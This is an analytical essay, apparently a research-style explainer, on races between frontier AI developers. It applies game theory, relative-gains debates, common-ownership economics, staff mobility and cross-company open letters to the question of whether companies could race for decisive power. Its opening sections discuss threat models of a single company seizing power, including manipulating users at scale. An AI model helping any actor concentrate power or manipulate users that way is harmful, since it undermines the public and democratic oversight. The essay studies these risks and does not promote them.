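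Outgrowing everybody else would be a slower route. In a separate 2025 essay, Davidson asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A company would start much smaller. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $65 billion in August 2026 was less than 0.1% of the world's output. If that revenue doubled every year while the rest of the world's output grew by 3% a year, it would take about 11 years to overtake the rest. The company would also buy chips, electricity and buildings from other companies, which would share in its growth, and every government would have years to notice.

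Physical bottlenecks also hinder the military route. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. These are good reasons to doubt that a software company could defeat an army within months of a breakthrough.

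Political influence is a greater concern because it needs no factories. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranks AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments. He says they own large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could "brainwash". Chief executives rarely say this about their own industry. But a company caught manipulating its users could lose them and its licence to operate, so gaining influence this way depends on secrecy or friends in government.

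A government could also step in first, since it has powers over a company that no state has over another. OpenAI's founders seem to have expected this. In July 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, described the organisation's future as a non-profit, then a for-profit company, then a "Government project", with question marks for the date. But officials have to know what is happening inside the company and want to stop it. Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as chief executives, and the two could work together.

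### What the founders feared

The people who founded these companies took the possibility seriously from the start. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", structured as a non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world. The email is in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Internal Tech Emails' collection from court records.

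In a 2016 email, Musk wrote that DeepMind, the AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis and owned by Google, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*).

A year later Musk's colleagues had the same fear about him. By then OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and Musk wanted to run it. He proposed that he have "initial control", which he said would "change quickly" as they formed a board of 12 to 16 people. He would have had about a quarter of the influence on that board, which he thought might end up "deciding the fate of the world".

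On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that this structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had assured them that he didn't want such control, but they worried that he would keep it anyway, "despite current intent to the contrary". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and concluded that it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

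Jervis described this problem among states, whose leaders cannot guarantee what they will do later. Musk had told Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. They were also unsure about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough, and he resigned as co-chair the following February.

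OpenAI published these emails as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and had an interest in making him look power-hungry. The September email is also in the court record, so its wording isn't in doubt, but people arguing over who will run a company have reasons to exaggerate. Altman testified at the trial that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The trial didn't settle the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and he promised to appeal (Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026)).

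The fear has outlasted the quarrel. In April 2026, after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house, Altman wrote that a "ring of power" dynamic "makes people do crazy things" (PC Gamer, *"It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it"*). According to Quartz's summary, Amodei argued in a January essay that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down. Such talk also makes the speaker's product look impressive. But co-founders made the same point in private emails from 2015 to 2017, where a sales pitch would be odd.

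### Why a mistaken belief can be enough

Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of world domination could set off an intense security dilemma. The same reasoning applies to companies, because a very large prize matters even at a tiny probability. In the earlier example, a seven-week lead was worth $700 million to a company, too little to justify a risk with an expected cost of $2 billion. Now suppose the company sees a 1% chance that this lead will decide who wins a prize worth $1 trillion. That adds $10 billion to the lead's value, which makes the risk worth taking. Even a 0.13% chance would be enough, far below the 6% that someone would estimate by giving each of the four steps even odds.

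A company can race for power even if it thinks it will probably never get any. Its rivals see it hurrying and may wrongly conclude that it knows something they don't. This mistake is hard to correct, because a company that waits for proof may get it only when a rival has won. European countries' plans for quick victories before 1914 were just as mistaken, but they were still dangerous.

OpenAI's early emails show how this can work. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind probably had a more than 10% chance of succeeding within two or three years, and that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency". In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which proved badly wrong, and that there might be a real chance of AGI a few years after that. He wanted OpenAI to go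 from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

People who believe the prize is enormous don't always favour speed. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race".

### Racing for a very large prize

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks whether the fear of catastrophe would be enough to stop the race. The model has two states that are already racing, and the first to deploy AGI ends the game. Deployment costs I. It succeeds with probability π, and the leader then gets a prize, V. If it fails, both sides suffer a catastrophe, D. If the follower gets no part of the prize, then

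going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I,

letting the rival go first is worth −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe, D, appears in both lines and cancels out of the comparison, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad D is. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a side that holds its fire can expect to survive.

The larger the prize, the more risk it is worth taking to go first. If deployment costs 5 and the prize is 10, going first is better than following only if the chance of success is above 50%. That threshold falls to 5% for a prize of 100 and 0.5% for a prize of 1,000. A player who expects to win power and not just profit could therefore rationally deploy a system that it thought was 99% likely to cause a disaster.

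However, this result assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the player doesn't. The table adds the case in which neither deploys. It sets the cost at 5, the prize at 100 and the chance of success at 60%.

| | Catastrophe costs 200 | Catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Going first | −25 | −745 |
| Letting the rival go first | −80 | −800 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |
| Going first is better if the rival's deployment is | more than 31% likely | more than 93% likely |

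In both columns, going first is 55 better than following, and both sides would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls this the "suicide region", and it gets wider as D increases. But a player who sees some chance that the rival will hold back should be much more cautious when the catastrophe is worse, so fear of disaster can deter if there is some trust. Tan's result describes the end of a race, when no trust is left.

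Distrust of a rival's competence strengthens the incentive to go first. Suppose a player in the first column thinks its own chance of success is 60% and its rival's only 50%. Going first then prevents an expected loss of 20, a benefit that Tan calls the "saviour premium". That is more than the cost of 5, so the player would deploy even if the system had no value to it. The premium also grows with D, so those who fear catastrophe most may be in the greatest hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. Altman's email about Google is an early version of it, although he gave no reason for preferring someone else.

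The model assumes that the follower gets nothing. This is doubtful for companies, because they catch up quickly and customers buy from several of them. If the follower would get 40% of a prize of 100, going first is better only if the chance of success is above 25%, rather than 5%. At an equal split there is no reason to hurry. Tan therefore recommends a windfall clause, a promise made in advance that the winner will share its gains. In the first column of the table, the follower would have to get at least about 48% for the players to wait as long as their joint interest requires.

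A court can enforce a promise to share the prize if the prize is money, but if it is power over the courts, the winner can decide whether to keep the promise. Sharing the technology before anyone wins would be safer, and OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that wide access to AI would decentralise power. But a company that provides access through its own servers can withdraw it at any time. Publishing the model's weights would make the sharing irreversible.

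## Whether companies care about relative gains, and what shared owners change

Sharing the prize calms a race only if the players want the prize for itself. A player that mainly wants to finish ahead of its rival gets little from an equal split. Political scientists have long argued about how much states care about such relative gains. The question is more complicated for companies than for states, because the same investors often own parts of two competing companies.

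### The dispute about states

Kenneth Waltz thought that even large gains for both sides won't bring states to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its new strength, in a passage that the Open University quotes in its teaching material. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, defended this position with a simple formula for what a deal is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V).

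V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. Suppose a trade deal gives one state a gain of 10 and its rival a gain of 16. If k is 1, the first state values the deal at 10 − 6 = 4 and accepts it. If k is 2, it values the deal at 10 − 12 = −2 and refuses, even though it would have gained 10.

A much smaller k is enough to turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier numbers, mutual restraint gave each state 4, while a state that armed alone got 3 and left its neighbour with 0. Under Grieco's formula, mutual restraint is still worth 4 because both states get the same, but arming alone is worth 3 + 3k. Once k is above one third, a state does better to arm even if it is certain that its neighbour won't.

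Grieco's critics asked where k comes from. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern about relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. A state that cares only about its own welfare will still worry about a gap if the other side can use it to do harm later. Suppose there is a chance r that the state with 16 uses its advantage to take 30 from the state with 10. The deal is then worth 10 − 30r to the weaker state, which is 4 if r is 20% and −2 if r is 40%, the same values as when k was 1 and 2. So k can summarize how dangerous the rival is, and it should be close to zero where force is useless.

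Duncan Snidal made a different objection, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. For example, a state with k = 2 that compares itself with the average of its rivals refuses the deal if it has only one rival. If it has four rivals and only one of them is party to the deal, the average rival gains 4 and the deal is worth 10 − 2(4 − 10) = 22 to the state, so it accepts. Accepting puts it 6 behind one rival but 10 ahead of the other three.

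In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco replied that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons a state might worry about a gap in gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result didn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, still thought the result rested on two inaccurate assumptions. The average in the example above is also open to question, because a state that watches only its most dangerous rival isn't reassured by having three others.

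### What AI developers could do with an advantage

Some apparent concern for relative gains among AI companies is just competition for scarce goods. If chip factories can make only so many advanced chips this year, a chip that goes to OpenAI can't go to Anthropic, and each company will compete for it even if k is zero. The same is true of sought-after researchers. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post on the debate, makes this point about a border dispute between India and China, where one side's gain is the other's loss however they feel about each other. Users are less scarce, since one person can pay for two chatbots. Rankings are the purest case of a relative gain because only one model can be first, but first place is worth money only to the extent that customers, investors and recruits follow the rankings.

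Applying Powell's argument to AI companies means asking what one could do to its rivals with an advantage. A developer that earns more can buy more chips, train a better model and take customers from the others. This is a real danger, but the others stand to lose revenue, which they may win back with their next model. They should therefore care less about relative gains (have a lower k) than states that fear invasion, unless they expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

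Snidal's argument also gives Google a reason to cooperate with Anthropic. If Google refused to sell it computing power, Anthropic could buy more from Amazon or Microsoft, and Google would lose a customer without slowing a competitor much.

Google does sell to Anthropic, although its Gemini models compete directly with Claude. In October 2025 the two companies announced that Anthropic would get access to up to a million of Google's AI chips. OpenAI also rents capacity from Google. SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic in 2026, after merging with Elon Musk's xAI that February. Deals like these limit how large k can be. If the buyer gains three times as much as the seller, the sale is worth V(1 − 2k) to the seller, so a seller that agrees must have a k below one half. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual gains, but if Google minded Anthropic's success as much as Grieco's states mind each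 other's, it would probably have kept the chips for itself.

Companies sometimes do refuse to sell. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply cut Claude access for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power, so the shortage may explain part of the decision.

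### Managers who give up profit to win

All this assumes that managers care about a rival's gains only when those gains threaten them. Armstrong and Collopy (1996) tested this assumption in *Competitor Orientation*. Over nine years, they gave pricing problems to 1,016 people, mostly MBA students with work experience. In the basic problem, a low price would earn the company $40 million over five years and a high price would earn it $80 million. Some participants also learned what a competitor would earn.

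| What participants learned about the competitor | Competitor's profit at the low price | Competitor's profit at the high price | Share choosing the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 14% |
| It could suffer a heavy loss | −$100 million | $40 million | 34% |
| It could finish ahead | $20 million | $160 million | 60% |

Participants who knew the competitor's profits were much more willing to give up half of their own. Under Grieco's formula, a person should choose the low price in both of the last two rows if their k is above 0.4. The competitor earns $120 million more at each price in the last row, so the difference between its profits at the two prices is unchanged, and the formula predicts that the same share of participants will choose the low price in both rows. The jump from 34% to 60% suggests that many people care more about finishing first than about the size of the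 gap. But when the forecasts covered 20 years instead of five, the order reversed, to 45% and 30%, and Armstrong and Collopy had no explanation.

In another version, participants had no reason to expect that a low price would drive a competitor out and bring profit later. They looked back on two managers' results and chose which manager to keep, knowing that the two managers' divisions would sell for almost the same price. Still, 43% kept the manager who had earned less. One participant wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors." Those with more business education chose the less profitable option more often (55%, against 38% of those with the least), but these were different groups of people, so the education may not have been the cause.

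An older experiment that Armstrong and Collopy describe is even closer to an AI race. Two players each chose black or red. Each got 8 if both chose black and 5 if both chose red. If they differed, the one who chose red got 2 and the other got 1. This is a stag hunt, and black earns more on average if the other player is more than 40% likely to choose it. Players who saw only their own earnings chose red about a third of the time. Among players who also saw the other's earnings, almost 90% of the last 20 choices were red. AI developers see each other's benchmark scores with every release. If the finding carries over, public rankings make restraint harder even when nobody has a reason to fear the leader.

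These decisions were hypothetical or had small stakes, and a chief executive who answers to investors might behave differently. Armstrong and Collopy therefore also looked at 20 large American companies whose managers had described their pricing aims to a researcher in the 1940s and 1950s. Companies that aimed for market share earned lower returns than those that aimed for profit, in that period and in each of the next three nine-year periods. All four companies that pursued only profit survived to 1994, while four of the six that pursued only market share failed.

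However, the companies were in different industries, and Armstrong and Collopy didn't compare them with others in the same business. The profit-seekers included DuPont and General Electric, while those focused most on competitors included National Steel and the grocery chain A&P. Steel and groceries may have been harder businesses to make money in, and the returns already differed before the interviews began. Armstrong and Green later reviewed newer evidence and again concluded that trying to beat competitors hurts profits, adding that managers seemed to take little notice.

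The experiments are stronger evidence that some people have such motives than that companies act on them. *Motivations for Choice*, a study of international politics, is consistent with the experiments. It found that the importance of relative gains depended on the person, the opponent and the situation, so it is risky to assume a single k for a whole industry.

### What a shared owner does to the formula

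Common ownership, in which the same investors hold stakes in competing companies, gives companies less reason to seek gains at a rival's expense. An investor who owns part of two rivals gains nothing when one takes a dollar of profit from the other. If managers serve such investors, they should treat a rival's profit as partly their own.

Vives (2019), in *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*, describes a company that maximises its own profit plus λ times the profits of its rivals. An ordinary company has a λ of 0 and a member of a cartel has a λ of 1. Grieco's formula fits on the same scale. Dividing it by 1 + k gives

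V − [k/(1 + k)]W,

so a state with k = 1 has a λ of −0.5, and one that cares about nothing except the gap has a λ close to −1.

A positive λ can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the earlier example, mutual restraint gave each player 3, and a player that defected alone got 4 and left the other with 0. With a shared owner, mutual restraint is worth 3 + 3λ to each player, and defecting alone is still worth 4. If λ is above one third, a player that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. At a λ of 0.5, a player should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

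How large λ is depends on who else owns the company. Suppose a fund has 10% of two rivals and a founder has 40% of one of them. If managers weigh their owners by the size of their stakes, that company's λ is

(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.4² + 0.1²) = 0.06.

If the founder sells out to thousands of small investors, λ rises to almost 1, because the fund is then the only owner large enough to have influence. But a fund with a tenth of the shares seems unlikely to turn two competitors into a cartel. According to Vives, the average λ calculated this way among America's 1,500 largest companies doubled from about 0.35 in 1985 to 0.70 in 2015. These figures are probably best read as upper limits on the effect of shared owners.

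### Softer competition could mean faster research

Shared owners might not slow an AI race, and *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2019) shows why. In its model, a company's research lowers its own costs and, by spillover, its rivals' costs too. Without shared owners, companies do too little research because rivals get part of the benefit for free. With shared owners, each company puts some weight, λ, on its rivals' profits, so it counts part of that benefit when deciding how much research to do. If three companies each pick up half the value of the others' research and λ is 0.5, research is worth 50% more to each of them than it would be without shared owners, at a given level of output (1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.5).

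Softer competition also reduces output, which makes cost-cutting research less useful. López and Vives find that the net effect of shared ownership depends on spillovers. When spillovers are low, more shared ownership reduces both research and output. At intermediate levels it increases research but still reduces output, and at high enough levels it increases both. AI companies catch up with each other within months, so their spillovers are probably high, and shared owners might want them to do more research.

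The model doesn't include danger. In Gan's model of three racing companies, research also exposes rivals to catastrophe, so a shared owner would want delay. One investor who owned all three would choose the rule that cut the risk from 75% to 5.8%. A partial stake could help too. In the earlier example, a month's delay by one company raised everyone's chance of survival by 2% and cost that company 2.75%, nearly all of it because its rivals became more likely to win the prize. A company that counted a share λ of its rivals' value as its own would regain some of that loss and also value their survival. It would agree to wait once λ reached about 0.12 for both rivals, or 0.23 if it had a stake in only one.

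### The evidence from airlines

Most of the evidence on common ownership comes from US airlines, because ticket prices are public and every route is a separate market. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014) found in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* that prices rose on routes where the competing airlines came to share more of their owners. They also had something close to a natural experiment, because the fund manager BlackRock bought a competitor, Barclays Global Investors, which increased common ownership on some routes and not on others. Prices then rose more on the affected routes, as Tecu (2021) recounts in *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years*.

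Critics doubt that ownership was the cause. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, attribute the correlation to market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership and can move with prices for other reasons. A reply, *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'*, calls this factually incorrect and objects that the test meant to hold market shares fixed didn't do so. Researchers also dispute how to treat bankrupt airlines. The effect disappears if they assume that shareholders have no control over a bankrupt airline, but becomes stronger if they leave bankrupt airlines out.

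How a fund would influence fares is also unclear, since no fund manager tells an airline what to charge on a given route. Tecu, defending her own study, answers that owners can affect fares without intervening. An investor with a stake in every airline has little reason to push any of them to compete harder, and may tolerate pay packages that don't reward managers for competing.

*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) reports that shared ownership of airlines by the three big index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was associated with lower fares, while shared ownership by other investors was associated with higher fares. One explanation is that index funds own shares across the whole economy, including in the companies that buy plane tickets. Such an owner should also care if an AI accident ruined its other holdings, which gives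 it a reason to want safety that investors who hold only the developer's shares lack. But it would also benefit if cheaper AI made thousands of other companies more productive, so it might want AI developers to hurry.

### Who owns the AI developers

The same few companies have put money into several competing developers. The table gives the stakes as the companies announced them, except for Google's share of Anthropic, which comes from court filings. Later funding rounds have changed the percentages.

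| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 27% (October 2025) | Up to $5 billion (November 2025) | – |
| Google | – | 14%, without votes or a board seat (early 2025) | Through a stake it bought in SpaceX in 2015 |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion (February 2026) | $8 billion (committed by November 2024) | – |
| Nvidia | $30 billion (February 2026) | Up to $10 billion (November 2025) | Took part in a 2024 round |

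The fund manager Fidelity bought into all three developers in 2024 and 2025. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are among the largest shareholders of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia. But they have limited power over some of the companies in the race, because Google's founders hold about half the votes in Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta.

A 14% stake gives Google a λ of about 0.14 towards Anthropic, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it about 0.27. Both are below the one third that turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, although Microsoft's is above the 0.23 in the example from Gan's race. The effect is also one-way, because Anthropic gets no share of Google's profits and so has no matching reason to compete less hard with Google.

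OpenAI and Anthropic share an owner, Microsoft. At the valuation reported in November 2025, $5 billion from Microsoft would buy about 1.4% of Anthropic. If OpenAI's managers weighed the interests of their two largest owners, Microsoft and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, by the size of their stakes, they would count each dollar of Anthropic's profit as about three cents of their own. That estimate is high, because the Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and so has more influence than its stake implies.

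In a January 2025 report, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the investors had received rights to revenue and some rights to be consulted or to exert control, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investors' cloud services. The staff worried that the partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and for the developers to switch suppliers, and that the investors could learn sensitive technical and business information. They presented these as areas to watch and didn't conclude that the partners were competing less.

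The spending commitments may matter more than the shares. When Microsoft announced its investment in Anthropic, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. At a 20% margin, Microsoft would earn $6 billion from those sales, and its $5 billion stake would have to more than double in value to earn as much. Nvidia is in a similar position because it sells chips to nearly all the competing developers. Owners that are also suppliers want developers to be profitable eventually, but until then they benefit when developers spend heavily on computing power, and a developer that slowed down would probably spend less.

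### Signs of softer competition

The clearest case of restraint came from a contract. Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own. The companies dropped that restriction when OpenAI reorganised, and within weeks Microsoft had set up a team to work on superintelligence. Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits before the reorganisation and kept a large stake afterwards, but that financial interest evidently wasn't enough to stop it from starting its own effort.

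In October 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also asked its investors not to fund five competitors, including Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI would have had less reason to ask if it had expected shared investors to protect it from competition. It was more likely worried that they would give its competitors information or money. Within about a year, several of them had invested in those competitors anyway.

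Developers have not visibly slowed their releases of new models as these cross-holdings have grown, and the price of a given level of ability has kept falling. This is weak evidence, because the race might have been faster with separate owners. Economists could compare hundreds of airline routes, some with shared owners and some without, but the leading AI developers all compete in more or less one world market. A better test would be whether developers with the same investors delay releases for each other more often, or share safety research sooner, than developers with different investors.

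## Researchers who change employers and companies that split off

Competing AI developers share investors, and researchers can leave one frontier developer to join its closest competitor, as many do. Governments work hard to stop weapons scientists from moving to rivals in this way. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners paid thousands of former Soviet weapons experts to do civilian research so that they wouldn't take their skills to other countries.

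Researchers who change employers spread methods, habits and personal contacts between companies. This could make restraint easier, but some researchers leave to start new companies, which could make it harder.

The most detailed figures come from the data company Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

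In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. A company that grows quickly will have a high ratio even if people often leave, so the comparison has to account for growth. If a company's staff grows by a share g in a year, and it hires R people for each one who leaves, then departures equal g/(R − 1) of the staff it started with. Zeki puts Anthropic's growth at 152% a year and OpenAI's at 97%, which gives departures of about 7% and 21%. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022, but they suggest that Anthropic keeps its people better than OpenAI does.

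SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, also ranked Anthropic first. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

### Why they can leave

Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, which has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872. These agreements bar people from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this refusal helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Engineers who changed jobs took their know-how with them, so one company's advance soon helped the others. Each employer would have liked to keep its own staff from leaving while hiring from the others, but if every employer had restricted its staff, this exchange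 of know-how would have stopped.

Researchers changing employers can help the industry but hurt the company in the lead. Google DeepMind has reportedly used non-competes in London to keep some departing staff from joining competitors for up to a year. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so much of what a researcher knows would be out of date after a year. California generally doesn't enforce non-competes, so researchers there can join a competitor while their knowledge is still current.

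Trade-secret law still applies there, but it protects specific information, such as code or documents, not general skill. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's engineers to get xAI's secrets. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it described what the engineers had done but no misconduct by OpenAI itself. Apple is also suing OpenAI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Apple accuses OpenAI of using internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates. Lawsuits may deter people from copying files, but researchers who change employers still remember which experiments failed.

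So companies use money to try to keep people. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That month Meta also agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its work on superintelligence. Several of Wang's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Google reportedly spent $2.7 billion in 2024 on a deal that brought back the researcher Noam Shazeer, but he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

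Secrecy can also drive people away. In 2025 DeepMind began delaying some papers by six months so that competitors couldn't benefit from them. Zeki's researchers think the delays made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. If they are right, the policy also helped competitors by sending them some of the scientists who produce such findings.

### Whether caution travels too

People who change jobs can bring safety methods with them as well as techniques for faster training. Frontier safety policies are a good test of how much this matters. These policies state which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what safeguards it will need if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

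In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says companies copy practices that customers and recruits find appealing, which he calls a "race to the top". He adds that when Anthropic published its policy, people at other companies pushed harder for something similar.

Staff movement explains at most part of this. It helps to explain the idea's origin, since Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, whose non-profit helped to develop it. But OpenAI could read Anthropic's policy online without hiring anyone. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one. Staff were therefore mostly moving towards the company that had the policy first, opposite to the direction in which the policy spread. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published theirs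 around February 2025, the deadline they had accepted at an international summit in Seoul. Friendships between staff may have helped the early followers adopt their policies, but a promise to governments more likely explains the later ones.

Researchers who change employers can also make a competitor's intentions easier to judge. Consider the stag hunt where a company should hold back only if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose the company puts that chance at 60% and then hires someone who used to work for the rival. If a former employee would speak well of a careful company 80% of the time and of a careless one 30% of the time, a good report raises the estimate to 80%, which makes restraint worthwhile, and a bad report lowers it to 30%.

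Bad reports may be common, because people often leave an employer they have stopped trusting. Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he saw no point in arguing with people he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share, according to Business Today (2026). The Decoder reports that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in the sincerity of its leaders. Butterfield thought rivals fear each other because they don't understand each other. Amodei worked at OpenAI for about five years, so his distrust can't come from a lack of contact.

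### Letters across company lines

Employees of competing companies have also acted together. In June 2024 Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to let staff speak about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI aren't yet regulated. They wanted four things:

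- no agreements that forbid criticism of a company over risks, and no threats to the pay or shares that critics have already earned;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- freedom to raise concerns in public, with trade secrets protected;
- no retaliation against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

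OpenAI prompted the first request by requiring departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing their shares, a practice it had dropped only weeks earlier. Outsiders might learn what a company intends from people who leave it, and these agreements block that channel. Only 13 people signed the letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

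In early 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter about trust between competing AI companies. Anthropic had turned down an arrangement with the Department of War over limits on military use, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. In TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories accuse officials of playing the companies off against each other and write, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." They were describing a stag hunt in which their own employers were players. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department anyway, though it said it had kept limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

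The largest joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. akrolsmir (2026) saved that day's list of 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technical tools and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The policy specialist Peter Wildeford says that many of those he spoke to want only the option of a pause (Nolan, 2026).

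Some signatories link the companies because they have worked at more than one. Daniel Ziegler signed the 2024 letter as a former OpenAI employee and the 2026 one as an employee of Anthropic. Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who used to work at Anthropic, signed both. John Schulman, the first name on the 2026 list, went from OpenAI to Anthropic to Thinking Machines in about six months.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, so it is weak evidence that staff can pressure their employers into acting, but better evidence of the companies' motives. If each company doubts whether its rivals would like to slow down together, a public list of their chief scientists should reduce that doubt. It doesn't show that they would keep an agreement, and a company gives up very little by supporting research into tools. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that xAI was conspicuously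 missing, so one of the competitors had made no promise. After chief executives backed Amodei's essay on pacing in September, subscribers sued four of the companies, alleging an illegal agreement, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

### Three companies out of one

Senior people from OpenAI founded three of the companies whose staff signed, and they gave different reasons for leaving.

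Amodei and several colleagues started Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. In the podcast, he denies that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because it was selling its models. He says they had their own view of how to develop powerful AI cautiously and honestly, and thought they would change OpenAI more by building a successful company on that view than by arguing with a boss. Anthropic had a version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. A year later, Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4.

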